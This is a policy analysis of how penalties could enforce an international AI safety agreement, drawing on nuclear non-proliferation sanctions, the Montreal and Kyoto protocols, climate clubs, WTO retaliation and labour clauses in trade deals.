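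Dependence on other countries may be stronger in AI than it was in the Russian case. Russia could sell its oil to new buyers, but a country cut off from the few firms that make advanced chips would have trouble replacing them. Financial dependence varies more between countries. A Kiel Institute study reported by the science news service idw found financial sanctions especially effective against countries closely tied to global capital markets, such as Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. These countries would be easier to pressure than the United States and China, which lead in frontier AI.

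The greatest difficulty is that sanctions work slowly. Successful ones took more than four years on average, while a breakout in Gan's model takes a year or less. A's partners would therefore do best to agree on the penalty, and on which test reports would end it, before A grants any exemption.

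## What do arms control agreements show about penalties?

Arms control agreements state which weapons countries may not build, and many provide for inspections, but very few specify a penalty for cheating. Governments have therefore had to decide case by case how to punish it. The results are relevant to AI because a lead in AI, like these weapons, seems vital to the security of the countries that want it.

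The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has the longest record of enforcement. It lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons. All other members have promised not to acquire any, and in return may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

### From inspection to sanctions

Members without nuclear weapons must accept *safeguards*, the inspections and records that show whether nuclear material is going into weapons. If the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) finds a breach, the case goes through four steps, the first three of which *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes:

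1. Inspectors report the breach to the agency's director general.
2. The director general passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries.
3. The board makes a formal finding of non-compliance, calls on the state to correct the breach, and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.
4. The Security Council can make demands, impose sanctions or do nothing. Any of its five permanent members can veto action.

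No sanction follows automatically. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counts six states that the IAEA had reported by then.

| State | Year reported | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Condemned the breach; Iraq was already under an embargo for invading Kuwait |
| Romania | 1992 | Nothing; a new government had disclosed what the old dictatorship did |
| North Korea | 1993 | Urged it to comply; imposed the first sanctions in 2006 |
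| Libya | 2004 | Welcomed its decision to give up its weapons programme |
| Iran | 2006 | Demanded that it stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions |
| Syria | 2011 | Nothing |

A report led fairly directly to sanctions only in Iran's case, and the first sanctions still came 15 months after the board's finding in September 2005.

The IAEA's board can also settle a case without the UN Security Council. South Korea and Egypt had both failed to declare some nuclear experiments, and a single report on each satisfied the board, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. This leniency makes it easier for governments to admit small breaches, but it also invites complaints that the board favours some countries.

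### Whom the threat deters

In 1976 and 1977 the US Congress also passed laws to cut off economic and military aid to countries that imported equipment for making bomb fuel without adequate safeguards. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that these laws deterred several countries from seeking the bomb, although the sanctions imposed under them mostly failed.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that governments weigh the risk of sanctions before they start a nuclear weapons programme. Governments that depend heavily on American trade, aid or troops have the most to lose, so they rarely start one. The few that do tend to be isolated regimes that need little from the United States, so the sanctions actually imposed fall on the states least likely to yield.

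Miller tested this with global statistics from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that, from the late 1970s, countries that relied heavily on American support were less likely than before to seek nuclear weapons. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so in the decades after, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

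In *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller finds that sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes already under way succeeded in only three of 22 cases, or 14 percent, well below the 34 percent that Hufbauer and colleagues found for sanctions of all kinds. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) review the book in *Roundtable XI-9* and mostly find it convincing.

They mainly doubt that American laws deserve so much of the credit. The NPT had come into force a few years earlier, and in the mid-1970s the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. Miller found a similar pattern whether or not he took a country's NPT membership into account, but the treaty may still have affected countries in general. The historian Jayita Sarkar adds that the United States made so many exceptions that its policy was selective in practice, and some of the cases below support her.

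### South Korea, Taiwan and the states that refused

South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops, and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger both the alliance and loans for South Korea's power reactors. South Korea cancelled the plant in early 1976.

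Taiwan also gave in to American pressure in the late 1970s, but secretly resumed its work in the 1980s. It stopped for good in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence. Both countries had started their programmes before Congress passed its laws, which Miller says is why they underestimated the risk of sanctions. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, suggests that Taiwan may have believed the threat all along but expected to keep its work hidden.

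The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets. It soon resumed aid on a large scale while Pakistan's nuclear work continued. Andrew Coe, also in the roundtable, argues that the aid could not buy restraint because Pakistan expected to receive it either way. The United States cut aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

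India never signed the NPT, so its first nuclear test in 1974 did not break the treaty. The United States passed a law in 1978 to restrict nuclear exports to countries without full safeguards, but President Carter waived it to keep supplying India with reactor fuel. After India tested again in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions on both India and Pakistan. It lifted most of the sanctions in 2001, when it wanted both countries' support after the September 11 attacks. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction, even though India kept its weapons.

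Iraq had signed the NPT and passed its inspections while trying to enrich uranium at undeclared sites. Inspectors discovered the scale of this work only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq then gave up its weapons programmes under a UN embargo and intrusive inspections, but the embargo stayed in place until the United States invaded in 2003.

North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel, new reactors and better relations. The freeze lasted eight years, but the deal collapsed after the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits and North Korea started a secret enrichment programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Years of increasingly severe UN sanctions have not persuaded it to disarm. KEI (2020), a paper from the Korea Economic Institute, argues that extensive sanctions might have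 done more harm than good by worsening the lives of ordinary people, but that sanctions aimed at the weapons programmes could still slow those programmes.

### Iran from the first sanctions to late 2026

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction, to about 4 percent for most power reactors and about 90 percent for bombs. American sanctions had failed for years to stop the programme. The Security Council began adding its own in December 2006. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and Iran's oil exports fell by more than half. Miller thinks Iran then gave in for a time because it had expected sanctions only from the United States.

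Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67 percent, gave up almost all its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspections. With these changes, it would have needed about a year to make enough fuel for one bomb, up from two or three months. In return, it received relief from UN, European and American nuclear-related sanctions.

The deal also contained a *snapback*, a procedure for restoring the UN sanctions. Any other party could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously violating the deal. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief. Russia and China could normally protect Iran by vetoing new sanctions, but they couldn't stop a snapback this way, because a veto could only block the vote to continue the relief.

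Iran had no similar protection if the United States broke the deal. President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying. Iran's only real remedy was to stop complying too. It began exceeding the deal's limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed Iran's enrichment sites. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August, and the UN sanctions legally returned in September, over the objections of Russia and China. The snapback gets around a veto, but it cannot make states carry out the sanctions. A year later the UN committee meant to oversee them was paralysed (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers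 Iran to Security Council*), and Russia and China opposed attempts to revive it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader. After a ceasefire in April, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June that gave them 60 days to agree on nuclear limits and the removal of sanctions. They failed to reach an agreement, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the decision, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

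Bombing damaged Iran's nuclear sites but left inspectors knowing much less. Since June 2025 the IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which could be enough for up to ten bombs. It does not know the exact location of a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit on the day the 2025 attacks began. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that it would not discuss monitoring while the United States threatened further attacks (Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Iranian legislators also debated leaving the NPT that month (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

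In early December the talks were stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and the United States said it was blockading Iranian ports (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026). Iran's foreign minister said negotiations remained possible if Washington was serious about them.

### Why relief has to be credible

A government has little reason to give up a weapons programme if it expects to be punished anyway. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) argues that the United States used to have trouble making its threats believable, and now has trouble with its promises. Iraq remained under sanctions after it had disarmed. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal security assurances, but in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow Libya's government. The United States later withdrew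 from the Iran nuclear deal.

Miller suggests giving Congress a chance to reject each deal, so that later presidents and legislators are less likely to undo it. He also recommends granting relief promptly, for example with government guarantees for exporters, and even while other disputes with the country continue.

An AI agreement could lift penalties automatically, much as the snapback in the Iran nuclear deal could reimpose them. Once inspectors confirmed that a country had restored its testing rules, its access to chips or markets would return after 30 days unless the members voted to keep the penalty. A country might then restore its rules just long enough to regain access, so the members would probably also want a probation period. Automatic relief would do little good if a powerful member could still impose the same penalties on its own, as the United States did to Iran in 2018.

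### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but did not set up a body to inspect its members. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Many worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

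In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause but could not prove it, and Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Tougher penalties would have made little difference for most of that time, because no one could prove that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

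Inspectors can investigate breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, but in Syria their findings led to little punishment. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. International teams then removed or destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of its declared chemicals. But the Syrian government had kept some of its stockpile secret, and its forces continued to use chemical weapons.

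UN-backed investigators held the Syrian government responsible for several chemical attacks. In 2017 Russia vetoed UN sanctions over the attacks, and later that year the renewal of the investigation. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention responded in 2018 by giving their own inspectorate the power to name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria remained secretive about its weapons after both steps, and inspectors gained real cooperation only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

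### The right to match or withdraw

The main arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union contained no economic penalties. If one side cheated, the other could build the same weapons or leave the treaty, usually with six months' notice. Each government could carry out this threat alone, and would often have wanted to anyway for its own defence.

Before going that far, a government could refuse further agreements. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did not allow one. The United States stayed in the treaty but later said it could not conclude a new strategic weapons agreement until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. By then it badly wanted better relations with the West,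 which probably mattered as much as the American pressure.

Leaving a treaty punishes a country that cheats but also frees it from the treaty's limits. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy almost 2,700 missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Three years later it restricted exports to two Russian companies involved with the missile, a rare case of economic punishment over an arms control treaty. Russia kept the missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019, which left both countries free to build missiles of this type.

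### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear inspectors can measure the dangerous material itself. Bomb fuel comes from reactors and enrichment plants, and a state that diverts some will have less than its records show. A large AI data centre may be as conspicuous as an enrichment plant, but its computing produces no such material to measure, and anyone who obtains a copy of a finished model can run it elsewhere. Iraq's hidden nuclear programme shows the danger of inspecting only declared sites, so an AI agreement would need to let inspectors visit undeclared sites too.

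The civilian value of AI could make penalties more effective. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Many people expected otherwise, because nuclear power gives a country expertise, equipment and an innocent explanation for both. But these programmes also attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and give a country more to lose from sanctions, as the threat to South Korea's reactor loans illustrates. A country whose hospitals and banks relied on imported chips and AI models would be similarly vulnerable. Cutting off these imports would have little effect on a country that made its own, and civilian work can still provide good cover where there are no inspections, as it did for Biopreparat.

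Governments run nuclear weapons programmes, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. Their employees can report violations, like the scientist who exposed Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme, and they have customers abroad whom they do not want to lose. But companies also lobby for sales. Sarkar argues that the United States struggled to control nuclear exports in the 1970s because supplier governments and their firms were so eager to sell. AI developers and chipmakers would have the same incentive to resist a penalty that would lose them customers. An AI agreement could make governments responsible for large training runs on their territory, just as the NPT makes them account for nuclear material there, whoever owns it.

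AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. Uranium enriched to 90 percent is as useful for bombs now as it was in 1970, so the rules about it are not outdated. A limit on training computation may need revision every year or two. Enforcement of the NPT has also been slow. More than four years passed between the exposure of Natanz and the first UN sanctions, and almost nine more before the 2015 deal. In Gan's model, a secret AI breakout succeeds within a year. The 30-day snapback would be fast enough only if inspectors detected the breakout early and the sanctions affected the country quickly.

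Arms control and AI safety may differ most in what a successful cheater gains. A few nuclear bombs help protect a government from invasion, but they do not let it disarm its rivals. Other countries could therefore live with a failure of enforcement, as the United States did when it lifted its sanctions on India and Pakistan. American and Soviet leaders could likewise tolerate some uncertainty because each side had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war. If cheating on AI safety brings only gradual advantages, the right to match a violation may be enough to discourage it. If it could bring a decisive lead, the threat of penalties has to deter countries before they cheat. Threats that stopped countries from building nuclear weapons worked mainly on those that depended on the United States.

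## What do environmental, trade and labour agreements show about penalties?

Some environmental, trade and labour agreements set penalties in advance, while arms control treaties mostly leave governments to choose a penalty after a country has cheated. A few of the penalties set in advance have clearly changed what governments or companies did.

### Which treaties achieve their aims

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of research on whether treaties work. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 statistical studies of treaties among more than two countries. About 82 of these gave enough detail for their results to be pooled in a meta-analysis.

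*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments intended, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. In those five fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules were not associated with better results. This is discouraging for AI agreements that would rely on reporting alone, although a penalty still needs some form of oversight to trigger it.

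The evidence for enforcement is weaker than it sounds. The researchers converted every result to a Z-statistic, which shows how clearly an effect differs from zero but not how large it is. "No measurable effect" can mean that a treaty failed or that nobody has studied it well. Governments may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. And trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement provisions, as Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

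Reciprocity may explain why. According to *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) exchange concessions, so each has an interest in the others keeping their promises. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. AI safety falls in between, because a country that drops its tests may endanger people abroad without withdrawing anything it had traded to a particular partner. Treaties negotiated by small groups tended to do better, a more encouraging finding for AI, where a few countries matter most.

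### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an environmental treaty that worked. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs do the same damage wherever people release them. A country outside the treaty could therefore have benefited from other countries' cuts while taking over the production they gave up.

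The treaty's answer was to restrict trade with non-parties, in three stages:

- *The chemicals.* Members stopped importing the main CFCs and halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, from non-parties in 1990. They stopped exporting them to non-parties in 1993.
- *Products containing the chemicals.* Members drew up a list that included refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosols. It took effect in May 1992, and members that had not objected to it had a year to ban these imports.
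- *Products made with the chemicals but not containing them.* This category included many electronic goods, because manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with CFCs. An expert panel advised in 1993 that finding the traces would cost far more than it was worth, so members never introduced this ban.

Under the treaty text in UNEP's *Article 4*, a non-party could avoid the restrictions by obeying the same limits and submitting data to prove it. The restrictions therefore penalised countries for failing to control the chemicals rather than for refusing to sign the treaty.

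The threat of trade restrictions under the Montreal Protocol gave South Korea a stronger incentive to join. Its factories made 36 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and these could lose access to the American and European markets under the treaty. South Korea joined in 1992, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). At the time, a ban on goods made with CFCs was still only a possibility, and members later abandoned it as impractical, so even an uncertain threat may have helped.

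The trade restrictions were not enough to persuade most poorer countries to join. Apart from Mexico, very few joined before 1990, even though the treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. India and China, with almost 40 percent of the world's people, made clear they would join only if they received enough financial help. In 1990, members agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance. They set aside $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million to cover India and China.

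Membership then rose quickly. Each new member left the countries still outside with fewer trading partners, so the ban hurt them more. By 1997 the treaty had 163 parties, and the 24 remaining countries had only about 120 million people in total. The Multilateral Fund's listed budgets for 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion.

Cheap substitutes for CFCs also explain much of the Montreal Protocol's success. American manufacturers had argued that no affordable alternatives existed, but in 1986 the chemical company DuPont said it could have some on the market within five years, given the right incentives. Many firms then replaced CFCs faster and more cheaply than expected. Texas Instruments redesigned its production and saved more than $300,000 a year in cleaning costs. Sunstein (2007) notes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States, the largest producer, would have gained from cutting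 CFCs even if it had acted alone, so the penalty did not have to make it act against its own interests.

Nobody can say how much the trade ban, the fund and the substitutes each contributed. According to the policy researcher Duncan Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of the trade measures. The measures could encourage countries to join and stop companies from moving production to non-parties. The OECD found very few cases of companies doing this.

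Montreal Protocol members that missed their targets were treated more leniently than non-members. Countries could report themselves to a committee of ten members, which looked for an amicable solution. When Russia, Latvia and Lithuania fell behind in the 1990s, the other members recommended financial help for them. The other members also restricted exports of recycled chemicals by members still producing new ones illegally, because smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled. By 1997, estimates put illegal trade at 20,000 tonnes a year.

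Other treaties, including those on endangered species and hazardous waste, also restrict trade with non-parties. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) examined these precedents for negotiators of a plastic pollution treaty, who faced the same problem of countries benefiting from a treaty without joining it.

### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of rich countries for 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a 30 percent penalty, and lost the right to sell emission permits. If it emitted 100 million tonnes too much, its limit for the next period would fall by 130 million tonnes.

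The Kyoto Protocol's penalty depended on the offender's cooperation. Each country had to agree to its target for the next period, so it could ask for a generous one to cancel out the penalty or refuse to accept any target. It could also leave the protocol. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. It announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, before anyone could apply the penalty. The United States had signed the protocol but never ratified it, so the penalty did not apply to it.

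An AI agreement would have the same weakness if it punished a country for skipping tests on one model by requiring stricter tests on the next. The government could leave the agreement before the next model was ready, and the developer would keep the first model. A trade penalty like the Montreal Protocol's is different because leaving the treaty triggers it.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a *climate club* as a remedy for Kyoto's problem. Every member puts a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charges a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tested the idea in *Climate Clubs* (2015), using a model with 15 countries and regions.

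In the model, a country that acts alone considers only the damage its emissions do to itself. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide and a country suffers a tenth of it, the country will set a carbon price of $2.50. The average price, weighted by the size of real economies, is about 12 percent of what would be best for the world. Joining a club that requires the full $25 price therefore costs a country more than it gains from its own extra emissions cuts.

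The tariff makes joining the better choice. Suppose all the other rich countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price. Without a tariff, the United States would gain $7.0 billion a year from climate policy if it stayed out, and lose $1.2 billion if it joined. With a 4 percent tariff, it would lose $8.6 billion by staying out and gain $35.5 billion by joining, mainly because it could then tax imports from the remaining outsiders.

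Nordhaus ran the model for 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. These are some of the results:

| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with members coming and going |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with members coming and going |

A small tariff is enough to get countries to join a club with a low carbon price, but when the price is $100, even a 10 percent tariff does not bring them all in. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of the tariff to a country outside the club stays the same. A club for AI safety would have the same problem with strict standards. A tariff that persuaded a government to require a few weeks of testing might not persuade it to stop a training run that it expected would win the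 race.

Bourany (2024) likewise finds that a larger climate club has to accept a lower carbon tax. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) would give poorer countries with low emissions until 2055 to reach net zero and allow lower tariffs on any of them that stay outside the club. It would make no such concessions to the largest emitters.

In Nordhaus's model, a small tariff also avoids the problem that Barrett identified, that punishing usually hurts the punisher. The tariff benefits the country that imposes it because foreign exporters lower their prices to keep their customers. But economists who studied the American tariffs of 2018 found that American importers paid nearly all of the cost. Nordhaus also assumes that governments amend trade law to forbid non-members from retaliating, and that non-members comply. A country strong enough to compete in frontier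 AI would probably retaliate anyway.

He also warns about the case where damage becomes unlimited once emissions pass some threshold. Many different combinations of cuts could then keep the world below the threshold, and the club might survive one country leaving but not several joining and leaving. This warning applies more to AI than to his own example. Some of the feared harms from AI have such a threshold, since a single uncontrolled system might be enough to cause them.

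### What the EU's carbon charge has shown

The European Union has introduced a carbon border charge, which is narrower than a club. Since January 2026 it has applied to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, after a trial period in which importers only reported emissions. Importers have to pay about the same price as European producers for the carbon dioxide emitted in making these goods, minus any carbon price already paid abroad.

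This deduction gives foreign governments a reason to charge for emissions themselves. A government that charges its steelmakers keeps money that the EU would otherwise collect. Turkey passed a law in 2025 to create a carbon market, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium that year. Both had other reasons, but the EU's charge strengthened the case.

Carbon border taxes are likely to have only a small effect on total emissions. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour, 2025) estimates that even ideal border taxes would achieve only 3.4 percent of the emissions cuts that an ideal worldwide carbon price could, whereas a climate club could achieve 33 to 68 percent. The main reason is that a border tax affects only the emissions from producing traded goods. The United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a border tax on American electricity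 would hardly affect American power stations.

Russia challenged the charge at the WTO in May 2025, and India has objected strongly. That August, the EU promised the United States that it would look for more flexibility in applying it. Importers' first payments are not due until 2027, so it is too early to measure the effect on trade. But the EU has shown that a large market can make foreign producers measure and report something they used to ignore. A rule that buyers must see a model's test report could have a similar effect on AI developers that want European customers.

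### Retaliation at the World Trade Organization

The WTO has the most developed system of penalties between states. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts hears the case. A member that loses gets a reasonable time to change its policy. If it does not change it, the winner can ask permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to the amount of trade the winner is losing, and the winner must carry it out itself.

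The threat of retaliation has worked against the United States. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs on imported steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the tariffs in November 2003. The EU prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that Bush needed to win in the next election. He lifted the tariffs in December.

American steelmakers still got 21 months of protection, and the United States owed nothing for it. WTO penalties generally cover only the period after the deadline for compliance, so a country can break the rules, gain from it during the case and avoid penalties by stopping before the deadline. An AI developer could train several generations of models in 21 months.

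Limiting retaliation to the injured country's losses also favours large economies. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Ordinary tariffs would have hurt Antigua's consumers and barely affected the United States, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend its protection of American copyrights and other intellectual property instead. More than a decade later, Antigua had not used this permission.

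The WTO's dispute system became much weaker in December 2019. The United States, which complained that the Appellate Body was overstepping its authority, had blocked new appointments until too few members remained to hear a case. A country that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the appeal. The ruling then has no legal effect, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case over its ban on nickel exports, and the United States did so in 2023 over its newer steel tariffs.

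WTO members have found partial substitutes for the defunct Appellate Body. The EU, China, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate without WTO permission when the losing side appeals to the defunct body. This restores the threat of retaliation but leaves more of the judgment to the injured party.

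WTO members had made rulings almost impossible to block, because a panel's findings take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. But they required unanimity to appoint judges, and one member used that rule to disable the court. An AI agreement that copied the WTO's rule for adopting findings would also need a way to fill vacancies without unanimous consent.

The WTO's method of basing penalties on lost trade would be harder to copy. Arbitrators can estimate how much steel an exporter failed to sell, but not what a country loses when another country stops testing AI models for dangerous abilities. An AI agreement could instead list its penalties in advance, for example a fixed tariff for each month that a required test report is missing.

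### Labour rights, one factory at a time

Trade agreements have also tried to stop governments from neglecting labour laws to gain an advantage, which is similar to countries weakening AI safety standards to compete. *Labor clauses in trade agreements* finds that adding a labour clause is associated with an increase in exports of about 20 percent when labour rights are much worse in the exporting country than in the importing country. The increase is larger where the gap in labour rights is widest. This is evidence against the fear that rich countries use such clauses as hidden protectionism.

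Enforcing the clauses has been difficult. In 2008 American and Guatemalan unions complained that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws, and the United States took up the case under a regional trade agreement. In 2017 the arbitrators agreed that Guatemala had failed to enforce its laws at several workplaces, but rejected the complaint because the United States had not proved a sustained failure that affected trade. The outcome depended largely on competitive effects, so a coalition that had to prove that a country relaxed its AI rules "to compete" could easily lose in the same way.

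The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since July 2020, made two changes. It presumes that a labour violation affects trade unless the accused country shows otherwise. It also created a *rapid response* procedure, which is aimed at individual workplaces that deny workers the right to organise and bargain collectively. A typical case against a Mexican factory goes as follows:

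1. Workers or unions send a complaint to the US government, which has 30 days to review it.
2. If the evidence is good enough, the United States asks Mexico to investigate, which Mexico has 45 days to do. Meanwhile, American customs can hold the final settlement of duties on the factory's goods.
3. If Mexico confirms the violation, the two governments try to agree on a remedy. If they disagree about the facts or the remedy, a panel can examine the case.
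4. If the violation continues, the United States can withdraw the factory's tariff benefits. It can eventually refuse the goods of repeat offenders.

The first case, in May 2021, concerned a General Motors plant in Silao, where an old union had interfered with a vote on the workers' contract. The workers voted again that August and rejected the contract, and in February 2022 they elected an independent union. By early 2025 the United States had used the procedure more than 30 times, and the governments or companies had settled most of the cases without a panel's ruling.

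The results have not always been good for workers. The car-parts maker VU Manufacturing closed its plant in northern Mexico in 2023 after two cases against it. The first panel to issue a ruling decided in 2024 that it had no jurisdiction over a dispute at a mine. The procedure is also lopsided, since it applies to an American workplace only if the US labour board has already issued an order against it. Mexico accepted this because it depends heavily on the American market and was reforming its labour laws anyway.

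### Equivalents for AI

Members of the Montreal Protocol penalised outsiders by restricting trade in the regulated product. The AI equivalent would be a ban on importing frontier models that lack the required tests and products that contain them, such as a phone with an untested assistant. The ban would be easy to justify, because the product is the source of the danger, and it would protect the sanctioning countries' own developers from less careful competitors. However, Montreal's members gave up on banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, because they could not identify such goods. A drug or chip designed with an untested model would be just as hard to trace. A government could also use the model at home for research or military planning, which an import ban would not prevent. Smuggling would be easier too, because models can be copied digitally. Countries could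 still copy Montreal's exemption for outsiders that comply, so that a government that distrusted the agreement could keep its access by meeting the standard without joining.

An AI agreement could offer similar financial help to countries with little expertise of their own. A fund could pay for independent evaluators, testing tools and better security at data centres, and members could help a country that missed a deadline before penalising it. The United States and China do not need this money and would want something else in return for restraint, perhaps a share in the benefits of AI or better assurance about each other's conduct.

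AI has no close equivalent of the cheap substitutes for CFCs. A refrigerator works as well with a different coolant, but a government that wants the most powerful AI model cannot get the same advantage from a weaker one. Research could at least make the safety standard easier to meet. If a thorough test took two days instead of two months, a developer would gain little by skipping it, and a modest penalty might be enough to deter that.

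Narrow targeting may be the easiest feature to copy. An AI agreement could let members suspend market access for a single developer or data centre, which would spare the wine growers and bank customers who suffer under broader sanctions. It would also help distinguish a company's misconduct from a state's policy. The developer's government would have 45 days, as Mexico does, to investigate and correct the problem. If it refused, or had itself granted the developer an exemption, the other members could extend the penalty to the state.

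## Could countries that fail an AI safety standard be shut out of markets?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed excluding whole countries from markets, because suspending one developer's access does little about a government that has stopped supervising all of its developers. An international body would certify states whose AI rules met a common standard, and certified states would refuse AI products from uncertified ones.

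### How certification would work

1. *Standards.* Governments create an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards together with national regulators. These could require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. *National supervision.* Each country puts the standards into its own law and supervises its own developers. A country without the necessary experts can ask the organisation to monitor firms for it.
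3. *Certification.* The organisation checks whether each country has passed the laws and is able to enforce them. It certifies states, not firms or models.
4. *Import ban.* Certified countries admit AI products only if every country in the supply chain has a certificate.
5. *Export ban.* Certified countries may also refuse to sell chips, models and other inputs to uncertified ones.

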